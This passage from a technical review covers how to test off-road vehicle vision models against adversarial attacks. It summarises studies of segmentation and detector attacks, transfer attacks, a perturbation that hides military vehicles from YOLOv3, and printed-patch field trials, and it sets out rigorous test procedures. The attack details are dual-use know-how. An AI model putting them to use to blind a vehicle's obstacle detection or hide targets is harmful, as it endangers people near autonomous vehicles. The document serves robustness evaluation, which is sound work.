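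The four adversarially trained networks produced four of these "robustified" sets. Deoli and colleagues trained new networks on these sets in the ordinary way and validated the networks on the original images. The validation IoU was between 0.57 and 0.60, 9 to 12 points below ordinary training on the original images. The loss rose from 0.32 for U-Net and 0.37 for LinkNet to between 2.02 and 2.44. The team found the predicted masks poor and called the numerical results misleading because the training scores of 0.68 to 0.72 looked good.

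This final experiment used no attacks in training or testing, so it provides no evidence that robustified data makes a terrain model more robust. According to the code page, the project includes saved weights and the modified datasets, so another team could perhaps run the missing attacks and clean test.

Deoli and colleagues attribute the weak results to ambiguous classes and too little data, but they tested neither explanation. They suggest training the Unimog's model on only two or three surface types. Merging classes can raise a score by itself, because confusing two merged classes no longer counts as an error. A fair test would therefore merge the ten-class model's output after the attack and compare its score with that of a model trained on the merged classes. The result would support training with fewer classes only if the second model scored higher.

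### How a weak attack makes a model look safe

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) retested 22 adversarially trained models on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes. They used ten attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, several of which ran for 200 or 300 steps. The table gives pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labeled correctly, for three versions of the DeepLabv3 network on PASCAL VOC 2012. The second and third versions were trained on three-step PGD attacks.

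| Attack | Ordinary training | Half clean, half attacked images | Attacked images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.81% | 89.81% | 80.08% |
| Weakest of the ten for that model | 13.25% | 32.64% | 77.65% |
| One attack from the SEA set | 0.00% | 0.66% | 47.30% |
| Most damaging of the ten for each image | 0.00% | 0.00% | 46.16% |

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) is a set of four attacks with different losses. Which of the four produced that row is unclear because the paper's main text and supplement label the individual attacks differently.

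A tester who used only the weakest attack would conclude that the third model loses about 2 points, when it loses at least 34. The second model would seem to keep a third of its accuracy, although stronger attacks leave it with none. Halmosi and colleagues found that models trained on batches in which half the images were clean tolerated changes of less than about half a grey level. Ordinary models tolerated about a quarter of a level. Both figures are smaller than the brightness steps in an 8-bit image.

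These weak defences all performed almost as well as ordinary models on clean images, which is suspicious because making a model robust usually reduces its accuracy. On Cityscapes, for example, the DeepLabv3 that kept the most pixel accuracy under attack (68.76 per cent) had a clean mIoU of only 33.32 per cent, against 66.96 per cent for the ordinary version.

Processing clean and attacked images differently can also distort the comparison. Some earlier evaluations averaged the model's output for each clean image with its output for a mirrored copy, but did not do this for attacked images. This raised only the clean score. A vehicle test should use the same processing for clean and attacked images.

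Increasing the steps and the budget, as Carlini and colleagues advise, catches many weak attacks. The table below lists other warning signs for segmentation tests. Each is a reason to investigate before accepting a good score, though none proves that the attack is at fault.

| Warning sign | Possible cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| PGD does little more damage than noise | Steps too small, or the gradient does not reach the pixels | Measure how far the pixels moved |
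| An L2 attack does more damage than an L-infinity attack with the same budget | Different pixel scales or a poor search | Recompute both sizes from the saved images |
| The loss rises but few labels change | The attack keeps working on pixels that are already wrong | Exclude those pixels from the loss |
| An attack built on another model does more damage than a direct one | The target's gradients mislead the direct attack | Start the direct attack from the transferred image |
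| The defence costs almost no clean accuracy | The attack may be too weak to expose it | Run several different attacks and keep the worst result for each image |

### Attacks made for segmentation

Ordinary PGD is inefficient against segmentation because the loss gives more weight to pixels that are already misclassified. For each pixel, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that class. A misclassified pixel with p = 0.01 therefore has a gradient 99 times as large as a correctly classified pixel with p = 0.99. As more pixels become misclassified, they increasingly determine the direction of each attack step, although changing them further gains nothing.

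Segmentation attacks correct this in different ways. SegPGD gives most of the weight to correctly classified pixels at first, then gradually evens out the weights. One of the SEA attacks ignores misclassified pixels. CosPGD weights each pixel by how closely the model's output matches the correct label. ALMAProx instead searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify 99 per cent of the pixels.

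The choice of attack matters, but sometimes only modestly. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) collects results for an adversarially trained PSPNet with a clean mIoU of 74.78 per cent. With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, a basic iterative attack lowered this to 20.67, SegPGD to 20.59 and CosPGD to 17.05. The Szeged experiments used 200 or 300 steps, so these scores may still overstate the network's robustness. The paper concludes that segmentation models remain far from reliable under attack.

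Halmosi and colleagues found that no single attack was best against every model. An attack using cosine similarity tended to work best on ordinary models, while the SEA attacks did better on the more robust ones. A tester should therefore take the model's worst result across the attacks for each image, instead of using only the attack with the best average.

In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first perturb the pixels the model is least confident about, then spread the perturbation to more confident ones. They report that this attack is stronger than existing methods and that training on it makes models more robust. The approach could suit cluttered terrain, where a model may be unsure about the whole edge between grass and bush, but this needs testing on off-road images.

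*Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation of Autonomous Systems in Unstructured Off-Road Environments* presents an attack designed specifically for off-road scenes by researchers at Beihang University and a Guangzhou company. The attack is guided by the network's feature channels, the structure of regions and the edges between them. The abstract reports that it substantially degraded two networks with sparse, imperceptible changes. It gives no accuracy figures or perturbation budget, so the claim can't be compared with the Kaiserslautern results. Edges are a sensible target in off-road images, but a tester would need a comparison with PGD at the same perturbation budget before preferring this attack.

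### Small objects disappear first

Even a strong attack can look mild if the score mostly measures large areas. Background makes up 74 per cent of the pixels in the PASCAL VOC validation images. Under the combined attack, the DeepLabv3 model trained only on attacked images classified 46.16 per cent of all pixels correctly, but only 8.20 per cent of the pixels belonging to objects. Off-road images have a similar imbalance.

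The way a tester averages the IoU also matters. The usual class-wise method adds up the overlaps and unions for a class across all images, then divides the total overlap by the total union. The image-wise method computes the IoU for each image and then averages the results.

Suppose ten images each contain one log. The nearest log covers 10,000 pixels and the other nine cover 100 pixels each. If an attack erases the nine distant logs from the model's output and leaves the nearest untouched, the class-wise IoU is 10,000/10,900, or 0.92, but the image-wise IoU is 0.10. A vehicle that detects logs only when they fill much of the image may detect them too late to stop.

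Halmosi and colleagues found this pattern in the models with the highest attacked pixel accuracy, which had trained entirely on attacked images. For the larger of two such models on PASCAL VOC, the combined attack had these effects:

| Score | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 93.10% | 70.57% |
| Class-wise mIoU | 73.53% | 32.66% |
| Image-wise mIoU | 75.11% | 12.89% |

In their examples, the attacks deleted small birds completely but left more of a large bird. They suggest that the training protects large objects at the expense of small ones. For a terrain test, the image-wise score for obstacles is probably the more useful of the two, ideally with separate results for near and distant obstacles. The tester also has to decide how to score images that contain no obstacle, because counting each one as perfect would hide the problem again.

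### Attacks built on another model

*FSPGD* (Park, Park and Shin, 2025) argues that most segmentation attacks transfer poorly between models because they work on the final scores, which are specific to one model. Its attack instead changes the network's intermediate features, which different models are more likely to share.

FSPGD stands for Feature Similarity Projected Gradient Descent. It keeps the steps and projection of PGD but replaces the loss with

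L = λ L_ex + (1 − λ) L_in

Both parts use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Raising L_ex makes the features at each location less like those of the clean image. Raising L_in makes pairs of locations whose original similarity was above 0.5, such as two separate cars, less like each other. The weight λ rises from zero towards one during the attack, so early steps break up similar regions and later steps move the features away from the clean image.

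This loss needs no labels, but scoring the result still requires them. The table gives mIoU for attacks built on a PSPNet, with a budget of 8/255, 20 steps and a step size of 2/255. SegFormer and Mask2Former are transformers, unlike the other two networks. NI-FGSM is an older attack that carries part of its previous direction into each new step.

| Attack | PSPNet itself, PASCAL VOC | DeepLabv3, PASCAL VOC | DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | SegFormer, Cityscapes | Mask2Former, Cityscapes |
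|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 82.9 | 67.2 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| PGD | 7.7 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 48.9 | 59.7 |
| CosPGD | 1.8 | 64.4 | 26.7 | 50.3 | 60.5 |
| NI-FGSM | 7.7 | 38.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 | 50.1 |
| FSPGD | 3.4 | 16.8 | 3.3 | 41.3 | 47.3 |

CosPGD did the most damage to PSPNet but transferred worse than plain PGD to all four other targets. The strongest white-box attack can therefore be a poor choice for a transfer test. FSPGD transferred much better to DeepLabv3. Against the transformers, it beat NI-FGSM by only about 3 points, and both models kept more than two-thirds of their clean mIoU. Transfer was better in the opposite direction, and FSPGD attacks built on SegFormer lowered PSPNet's mIoU from 64.6 to 10.1 per cent.

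Transfer attacks can make a defended model look much safer than it is. Park and colleagues attacked a PSPNet defended with DDC-AT, a form of adversarial training that mixes clean and attacked images. Its mIoU fell from 74.0 to 66.1 per cent under the most damaging transfer attack they report. Halmosi and colleagues ran their ten white-box attacks on PSPNets trained by the same method, and the mIoU was 0.00 per cent on PASCAL VOC and 0.01 per cent on Cityscapes.

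Park and colleagues did not test off-road images, and in their main transfer tests the substitute and target models learned from the same dataset. A UGV attacker might have to build a substitute from public forest images while the supplier trained the real model on private ones. To imitate this, the tester should train the substitute on a different off-road dataset, map its classes to the vehicle's, and include at least one convolutional network and one transformer. The tester should also run the noise comparison on the transferred images.

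## Testing object detectors in images and simulation

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so an attack on it can only change labels. An object detector predicts how many objects are in the image, where each one is and what it is, and an attack can corrupt any of these predictions while leaving the others intact. A UGV will probably still stop for a person if the detector's box is slightly to one side, but it may not stop if there is no box.

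### From candidate boxes to a final list

Most detectors work in four steps:

1. Propose candidate boxes across the image, often thousands of them.
2. Score each candidate. An objectness score estimates whether the box holds any object at all, and class scores estimate which one.
3. Move and resize the boxes to fit the objects.
4. Remove duplicates. Several candidates usually surround one object, so the software keeps the most confident and deletes those that overlap it too much. Engineers call this non-maximum suppression (NMS).

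Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, propose boxes and then classify them, while one-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, do both in a single pass.

Each step can fail. A person half hidden by leaves may get no candidate box, or one with a confidence score too low to count. The class may be wrong, or the box may fit badly. If two people stand close together, NMS may delete one of their boxes as a duplicate, even without an attack. Winter and colleagues describe two attacks on this last step. ShiftAttack raises the confidence of a badly placed box until NMS keeps it instead of the good one. Daedalus shrinks the boxes until they no longer overlap, so NMS leaves many densely packed false detections.

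Detection transformers, a newer family of detectors that began with DETR, predict the final set of boxes directly. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) points out that they have no NMS step to remove duplicate boxes, so attacks on that step have nothing to exploit.

### Why one mAP figure is not enough

At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, a predicted box of the right size counts as wrong if it is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width. For a person half a metre wide, that is about 17 centimetres.

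If a detector finds all ten people in a set of images and makes no false detections, its average precision is 1.0. An attack that erases two of the people lowers this to 0.80. Another attack moves two of the boxes sideways by 20 centimetres, so that they no longer count as correct. If those boxes have the lowest confidence of the ten, average precision is also 0.80. If they have the highest, it falls to about 0.64 under the usual benchmark rule, which replaces each precision value with the highest one reached at that point or later. In that case, shifting two boxes slightly lowers the score more than missing two people does.

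A tester can avoid this by recording each target as correctly detected, wrongly labelled, badly placed or missed. A low IoU threshold, such as 0.1, separates badly placed targets from missed ones. The tester also needs to count invented objects separately.

### How the CEA benchmark separates the errors

Winter and colleagues work at CEA, a French public research organisation. They published their benchmark in February 2026 because studies of detector attacks used different pictures, scores and limits, which made the results almost impossible to compare. They took seven detectors trained on COCO, tested them on everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, and chose four attacks that alter the whole image:

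- CAA, the context-aware attack by Cai and colleagues, changes labels and alters other objects to match.
- EBAD also changes labels. It combines several substitute models and adjusts the mix by querying a victim model.
- OSFD distorts the features inside the network that matter most, and accepts any error that results.
- PhantomSponges adds nonexistent objects, using one fixed perturbation for every image.

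None of the four attacks is designed to make a detector miss objects, because Winter and colleagues found no recent whole-image attack of that kind with available code. This is the benchmark's biggest gap for a UGV that must not hit people.

The benchmark uses mAP and two scores of its own. The localisation score, AP_loc, is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a wrong label doesn't lower it. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of true objects whose most confident well-placed box has the right label. When EBAD attacked YOLOv3, CSR fell by 51.0 per cent and AP_loc by only 19.5 per cent, because most of the boxes stayed in place but had new labels.

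OSFD left YOLOv3 with an AP_loc of 5.2 per cent but a CSR of 25.6 per cent. About a quarter of the objects therefore still had a correct box and label, but false boxes must have ranked above many of the correct ones. A vehicle using this detector would see many obstacles that did not exist and miss some real ones.

An object with no box also counts against CSR, although Winter and colleagues describe the metric as independent of localisation failures. Dividing the number of correctly labelled objects by the number with a well-placed box would isolate labelling errors.

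The benchmark also measures how visible each attack is. LPIPS, a score that compares two images by their features inside a trained network, reflected the difference in visibility between OSFD and EBAD better than L-infinity size did. OSFD's changes were easier to see and had a higher LPIPS (0.19, against 0.11 for EBAD), even though OSFD had the smallest L-infinity size of all the attacks (7 on the 0 to 255 scale, against 10 for EBAD). The attacks' epsilon settings were not comparable, because epsilon limits the total change in EBAD but only the change per step in CAA. Winter and colleagues could hardly see changes with an average LPIPS below 0.2 and saw clear flaws above 0.3, though they did not run a study with viewers. LPIPS also varied widely between images under the same attack, so an average can hide a few images with obvious changes.

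### Poor transfer to one transformer

The table gives the percentage of clean mAP that six of the seven detectors lost. CAA used full knowledge of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and the EBAD attack queried YOLOv3. Swin is a transformer used as a backbone, the part of a detector that extracts image features.

| Detector | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD built on YOLOv3 | OSFD built on Mask R-CNN | PhantomSponges |
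|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 92.1% | 74.5% | 91.3% | 67.3% | 16.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 90.7% | 89.8% | 17.2% |
| DETR | 80.3 | 54.7% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 89.8% | 18.4% |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin backbone | 86.9 | 15.8% | 17.1% | 85.5% | 99.4% | 10.9% |
| YOLOX | 87.5 | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 76.1% | 19.1% |
| DINO, Swin backbone | 89.6 | 3.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 40.2% | 2.3% |

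Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer detectors, but their results support this only for DINO. DETR is also a transformer, and OSFD reduced its mAP by about 90%. YOLOX, which has no transformer, resisted CAA and EBAD fairly well, so a detector's age may matter as much as its architecture.

DINO's result also depends on the substitute model used to build the attack. OSFD reduced DINO's mAP by 15.4 per cent when built on Faster R-CNN, 27.3 per cent when built on YOLOv3, and 40.2 per cent when built on Mask R-CNN, the only substitute with a Swin backbone like DINO's. An attack built on a model more similar to DINO might reduce its mAP further.

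### What a direct attack does

Jayasundara and colleagues attacked the same kind of detector, DINO with a large Swin backbone, with full knowledge of the model. They targeted the encoder, which computes attention weights that set how much information each location in the image draws from other locations. The attack uses PGD to push the weights at detected objects towards a corrupted pattern, for example one that reverses their order so that the most relevant locations count least. The loss contains no term for boxes or labels.

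With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, this attack lowered DINO's mAP on COCO from 56.8 to 1.44, while random changes of the same size lowered it only to 56.2. Five older attacks built on other models had lowered mAP only to between 42.3 and 50.7, with about twice the budget. A tester with only those five results would have reported that DINO keeps at least 74 per cent of its mAP under attack.

Attackers may not need the exact model either. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) built PGD attacks on four versions of DETR and tried each attack on the other three. On COCO, the drop in average precision for the other versions was 94 to 109 per cent of the drop for the version attacked directly. For Faster R-CNN, it was only about half. On KITTI's road scenes, however, the figure for Faster R-CNN was 78 to 86 per cent, so an attack that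 transfers poorly on one dataset may transfer better on another.

A visible patch can also work against a transformer when it is placed away from the objects. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) placed a patch in the top left of the image to make DETR miss objects elsewhere, and did not count detections that the patch mostly covered.

### Training on a mixture of attacks

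*Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) extended adversarial training from classifiers to detectors, where the losses for class and position interact. To find which attacks make the best training images, the CEA team retrained YOLOv3 on VOC images altered by different attacks and tested each version against eight attack settings. The table gives mAP for the four settings that matter most, and each row includes the lowest score across all eight.

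| Training images | Clean | CAA | Strong EBAD | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| Strong EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% strong EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |
| 25% OSFD, 75% strong EBAD | 70.8 | 69.5 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 65.7 |

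Training on mixtures of the two attacks improved the worst-case score, though it did not give the best result in every column. The best worst-case score after training on a single attack was 53.5. Training on the mixture with 75 per cent OSFD raised it to 64.8 and lowered clean mAP by half a point. Winter and colleagues suggest that the two attacks complement each other because EBAD mainly changes labels while OSFD also disrupts positions.

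Mixing clean images with the attacked ones during training reduced robustness far more than it improved clean accuracy. When only a quarter of the training images were attacked with CAA, mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0, while clean mAP rose by about two points. Halmosi and colleagues found a similar weakness in segmentation models trained on half-clean batches.

Two details limit what the gains prove. Retraining on clean VOC pictures alone raised mAP under a weaker EBAD attack from 22.0 to 48.7, so the fair comparison for a defended detector is one retrained on clean pictures, not the original. The version trained on strong EBAD scored 70.0 on images with the weaker EBAD attack and 68.7 on clean ones, so the weaker attack evidently no longer worked on that detector. Winter and colleagues report no tests with attacks redesigned against the defended versions, and those tests matter most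 (see "Choosing a defence and checking that it works").

### Military vehicles at one to five kilometres

The benchmark's everyday photographs provide little evidence about distant targets. An older study from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, is closer to a UGV's search task. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, used videos of seven military vehicles, a pickup and an SUV, each driving in a circle. The videos cover ranges from 1,000 to 5,000 metres, but the study used only those up to 4,500 metres. The detector was YOLOv3, now many generations old.

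The team made a single perturbation to hide vehicles and added it to every frame, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They call it a patch, but it covers the whole image and nobody could print it and place it in the scene. They built it using only daytime infrared videos at 1,500 metres, then tested it at the other ranges.

| Range (metres) | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
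| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 94% |
| 2,500 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 78% |
| 3,000 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 84% |
| 3,500 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 84% |
| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 99% |
| 4,500 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100% |

The attack lowered the detector's score by the most points at 1,000 and 2,000 metres, where the detector had been reliable. The proportional loss was largest at 4,500 metres, but the detector found almost nothing there even without the attack. Random noise of the same size lowered average mAP by less than 1 per cent. The attack's perturbation with its pixels shuffled lowered it by 16 per cent, so the arrangement of the pixels caused most of the damage.

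The attack also worked on vehicle types not used to build it. A perturbation built from one armoured vehicle and the SUV cut mAP for the other seven by 94 to 100 per cent in daytime infrared. In visible light, the cuts from a perturbation built the same way varied more, from 55 per cent for a wheeled troop carrier to 96 per cent for the pickup.

The perturbations did not transfer well between cameras. The daytime infrared perturbation cut mAP by only 29 per cent on visible-light video, and the visible-light one by 7 per cent on daytime infrared. But each kind of video had its own trained detector, so the experiment changed the model as well as the camera. Van Lier and colleagues did not vary clutter either.

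### What simulation adds

A simulator can repeat a scene exactly and change only the pattern, which makes small differences easier to detect. Outdoor filming can't isolate the pattern this way because the sun moves and the vehicle takes a slightly different path on each approach.

For example, a tester renders 200 independent scenes with pattern A and again with pattern B. Both patterns hide the target in 50 scenes, only A does in 10, and only B does in 24. B therefore hides the target 7 percentage points more often. If each pattern had its own separate set of 200 scenes, the 95 per cent margin of error on that difference would be about 9 points, making the result inconclusive. With matched scenes, the margin is less than 6 points, because the scenes where both patterns had the same result no longer add noise.

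In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied this idea on a large scale. They took the patterns from 20 published physical attacks, placed them on vehicles and people in the CARLA driving simulator, and ran 48 detectors on the images. Each attack appears in the same 7,200 views, which combine three objects, three places, ten weather conditions, five distances and sixteen camera angles. Control sets show the same views with either no pattern or random noise.

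Their main score is recall, the share of true objects that the detector finds, because a physical attack usually aims to hide something. Recall does not count false detections. They define attack success rate as the relative fall in a score such as recall. For recall, this rate equals the share of detected objects that the attack hides, but only if the pattern never helps the detector find an object it had missed.

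The attacks lowered the detectors' average recall by up to 50 per cent for vehicles and by less than 20 per cent for people. Lian and colleagues suggest that the vehicle patterns worked better because their designers had accounted for three-dimensional shape, while most patterns for people are flat patches. Success rates varied widely, from above 70 per cent for the vehicle pattern ACTIVE to below 20 per cent for others. EfficientNet, RTMDet and the YOLO models were the most robust, and high accuracy on clean images did not correspond to high robustness.

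That ranking has the same weakness as DINO's result in the CEA benchmark. The patterns came from earlier papers and had usually been designed against older detectors, so a high ranking shows that a detector resisted those patterns, but not that it would resist one designed for it. The 7,200 views also show only nine combinations of object and place, so the benchmark is better evidence of how angle and weather affect results than of how results vary between sites.

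*Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents the Discrete and Continuous Instant-level (DCI) dataset, which covers more than 20,000 locations but only one car model. CARLA renders the background, and a second renderer draws the car and lets an attacker compute gradients. Across these locations, the most damaging of three adversarial patterns lowered average precision from 65.4 to 41.6 per cent for YOLOv3 and from 73.4 to 65.7 per cent for the newer YOLOv6.

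In seven road scenes, the average effect on YOLOv3 ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 7. The gain is hard to interpret because it occurred in a scene with a published score of 98.8 per cent. Adding 7 points to that would exceed 100 per cent, so the published score cannot be the clean one. The losses for another scene, a traffic circle, match the dataset's overall averages almost exactly, which suggests a copying error. Outsiders can't easily check because the data are available only on request. The dataset is better evidence that results vary by scene than of how much they vary.

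### Where rendered scenes fall short

Both simulations use a road-driving simulator, and neither grades its scenes by vegetation. Simulators often draw leaves as flat, repeated pictures. A detector may separate a vehicle from such foliage more easily than from a real hedge, or may fail because the foliage looks unfamiliar. The DCI method also renders the car separately and pastes it into the scene, so any grass in front of the wheels must be cut out and layered correctly, or the car appears to stand on top of it.

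Simulators also reproduce light and cameras imperfectly. CARLA can move the sun and change the weather, but patches of sunlight on moving leaves are much harder to simulate. A real camera on rough ground adds motion blur, sensor noise, glare and compression, any of which may weaken a fine pattern. The simulated pattern also has exactly the colours its designer chose, but printing may change them (see "Testing physical patterns in the field").

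Before relying on the simulator, a tester can film some real scenes without an adversarial pattern, recreate them in simulation and compare the detector's misses. If the detector finds 95 per cent of rendered people in bushes but only 70 per cent of real ones, the rendered clutter is too easy. The simulator may still be useful for choosing which angles and distances to try outdoors.

### What to report

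The same attack can affect two implementations of one detector very differently. Winter and colleagues tried an older attack called TOG on two implementations of YOLOv3. The attack lowered mAP from 78.7 to 1.9 per cent on the implementation it was built for, but only from 75.8 to 59.5 per cent on the other. Image size can matter just as much. Under an attack on DETR, mAP was 13.2 per cent at the image size the attack software used, but 66.6 per cent after they resized the same images to their original dimensions. The report should therefore give the weights file, software version, input size and NMS setting as well as the detector's name, and the attack should run through the vehicle's own resizing.

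Testers should state the minimum confidence for a box to count and the IoU it must reach. In the TNO study, a faint perturbation of 4/255 lowered mAP from 0.59 to 0.39, but precision rose from 0.72 to 0.85 and recall from 0.70 to 0.72. mAP covers boxes at many confidence levels, while precision and recall describe results at a single confidence threshold. Testers should report recall and false detections at the threshold the vehicle uses, fixed before the attack, and include mAP for comparison with other studies.

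Results should be reported by object size because the same error in pixels lowers IoU more for small boxes. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person half a metre wide is 50 pixels wide at 10 metres and 10 pixels wide at 50 metres. A sideways error of four pixels gives an IoU of 0.85 at 10 metres but 0.43 at 50 metres, which counts as a miss if the threshold is 0.5. Reporting results separately for several ranges of box width, in pixels, helps distinguish this effect from the attack's.

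The tester should report results separately for each group of background clutter. The tests should also include some scenes with no target, since these are the simplest way to find out whether a pattern among the leaves makes the detector report a person who isn't there.

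## Testing physical patterns in the field

Outdoors, printing, the camera's lens and its image processing can all change a pattern before it reaches the model. A field trial therefore has to record how the pattern appeared in the camera's images as well as what the vehicle did.

### From the file to the camera

A printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and ink spreads slightly, so the printed pattern differs from the digital file before it reaches the field. Glossy paper also reflects the sky, which changes how the pattern looks outdoors.

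Distance usually matters more. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a square sheet 0.6 metres wide is 120 pixels across at 5 metres, 60 at 10 metres and only 12 at 50 metres. At long range, several details of the pattern fall on one pixel and blend together. Turning the sheet 60 degrees away from the camera also halves its apparent width. A sheet 1.2 metres long lying flat on the ground looks only about 12 centimetres tall to a camera 1 metre above the ground and 10 metres away.

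Driving over rough ground adds motion blur. If the vehicle pitches at 20 degrees per second during a 10-millisecond exposure, the image smears by about 3.5 pixels. The smear is nearly a third of the upright sheet's height in the image at 50 metres, but only 6 per cent at 10 metres.

Light can change how the pattern appears to the camera from one second to the next. In direct sun, the palest parts of the pattern may all reach the camera's maximum value, which erases the differences between them. If bright sky fills much of the picture, the camera may shorten its exposure and darken the pattern. Branches cast shadows that add unplanned edges, and grass hides the lower part of the pattern. Branches and grass can also hide the target.

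The lens itself can also cause errors. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately scratched one of the two lenses of a commercial stereo camera. Where the scratch produced a streak in the image, the camera measured a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away. An off-road vehicle's lenses can get scratched or muddy in normal use, so the tester should photograph both lenses before and after each session.

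### A trial procedure

The vehicle should approach the same target on the same route with no pattern, with a harmless pattern and with the test pattern. The sheets carrying the two patterns should match in size, material, position and overall colour. A copy of the test pattern, cut into squares and rearranged, would work as the harmless pattern. Testing with the harmless pattern measures the effect of putting any strange sheet beside the target.

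1. Fix the software version, speed, failure event and number of sites before the first run.
2. At each site, run the three conditions one after another in random order.
3. Clear the vehicle's map and tracking memory before every pass. Otherwise it may avoid an obstacle that it remembers from the previous pass.
4. Log distance with an instrument independent of the vehicle's cameras, such as a laser rangefinder. Log the light at the target, the sun's direction, the wind and the camera's exposure settings.
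5. Record images, detections and driving commands from before the target comes into view until the pass ends.
6. Move to a new site and repeat, covering different times of day.
7. Score each pass as one encounter, then count the frames.

Randomizing the order of the passes prevents changes during the day from looking like an effect of the pattern. If the tester always ran the clean passes in the morning and the passes with the test pattern in the afternoon, a low sun could cause the whole difference between them. A safety driver can brake after the scoring distance, which protects the vehicle without changing the result.

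Testers need to record the whole encounter as well as frame counts, because 25 missed frames out of 100 matter far more just before the braking point than at long range. The log should therefore include the distance at which steady detection began and the longest unbroken run of misses. "What an accuracy drop says about reliability in use" explains how to convert frame results into encounter results.

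In a hypothetical test at 60 sites, the vehicle fails 3 times with no pattern, 6 times with the harmless sheet and 21 times with the test pattern. The test pattern adds 18 failures, but the harmless sheet alone adds 3, so the pattern's design accounts for 15 failures in 60 encounters, or 25 percentage points. If the vehicle failed only with the test pattern at 17 sites and only with the harmless sheet at 2, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 13 points, so the effect is real but its size is still uncertain.

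Ten passes under each condition at six sites would be a much weaker test, but they would show how much the result varies when nothing has deliberately changed.

A trial in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) shows why the independent distance log matters. A UGV drove towards two printed patches and stopped 2 metres away, collecting about 144 pairs of stereo images per test. It carried no lidar or other depth sensor, so the researchers had to derive the reference distances from image matching. A rangefinder would have given distances independent of the cameras under test. The image pairs from each test come from a single approach, so they count as one encounter.

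### The desert trial

The clearest negative result comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a drone to film a Jeep driving around a property in the Californian desert with cabins, trees, brush and rubble. The Jeep raised dust and passed under foliage. They recorded 22 video sequences, some with patches and some without, mostly from a height of 400 feet (about 120 metres).

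The team tested four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN. One had only its original training on everyday photographs, and the others had further training on satellite, aircraft or low-altitude drone images. The patches worked well when the team inserted them into image files. For the version trained on drone images of a military truck, mean average precision (mAP) was 0.71 both on clean images and with a patch of random pixels. The small optimised patch lowered it to 0.14, and the large one lowered it to 0.02.

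The patches caused that collapse mainly by adding false detections rather than by hiding the truck. Average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 and 0.73. A UGV with this detector might have stopped for objects that did not exist, but it would still have found most of the real ones.

In the desert, the team fixed printed 4-by-4-foot (1.2-by-1.2-metre) sheets to the Jeep's roof and placed others on the ground along its route. They found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

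A failure like this could come from a mistake in the software or the printing, so the researchers made further checks. Close-up phone pictures of the printed patches produced many false detections, while a picture of a white wall produced none. Patches inserted digitally into the desert images also worked. But a phone picture of the Jeep with several printed patches attached showed no false detections on the patches. The printed pattern could therefore affect a detector, at least from close up, and the scene's scale or lighting probably weakened its effect.

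Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale is the main reason their printed patches performed poorly in the field. They designed one patch to be 160 pixels wide in satellite images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, which is equivalent to 48 metres on the ground. The printed sheet would be only four pixels wide at that resolution. In a separate digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its original size eliminated its effect. However, a patch designed using random changes in size did no better in the field, so scale may not be the whole explanation.

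The trial used one vehicle, one site and one attack method. Even if all 22 sequences had contained a patch and counted as independent encounters, the true success rate could have been as high as 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For all but one patch, the team also left out a standard step meant to help a pattern keep working when the view changes. The results show only that these patches did not work against these detectors from the air, which is a narrower finding than the team's conclusion that such attacks do not seem to pose an immediate threat to safety-critical AI systems.

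### Which lessons carry to a ground camera

If a printed pattern fails outdoors, the tester should try it close to the camera and then insert the digital version into the field images. Failure in both checks suggests a problem with the attack, while success in both suggests that something about the outdoor view weakened the pattern. Field tests should also compare the pattern with simple camouflage or a decoy. Hartnett and colleagues point out that an adversarial patch matters most if it works at least as well as these methods, but they did not test this.

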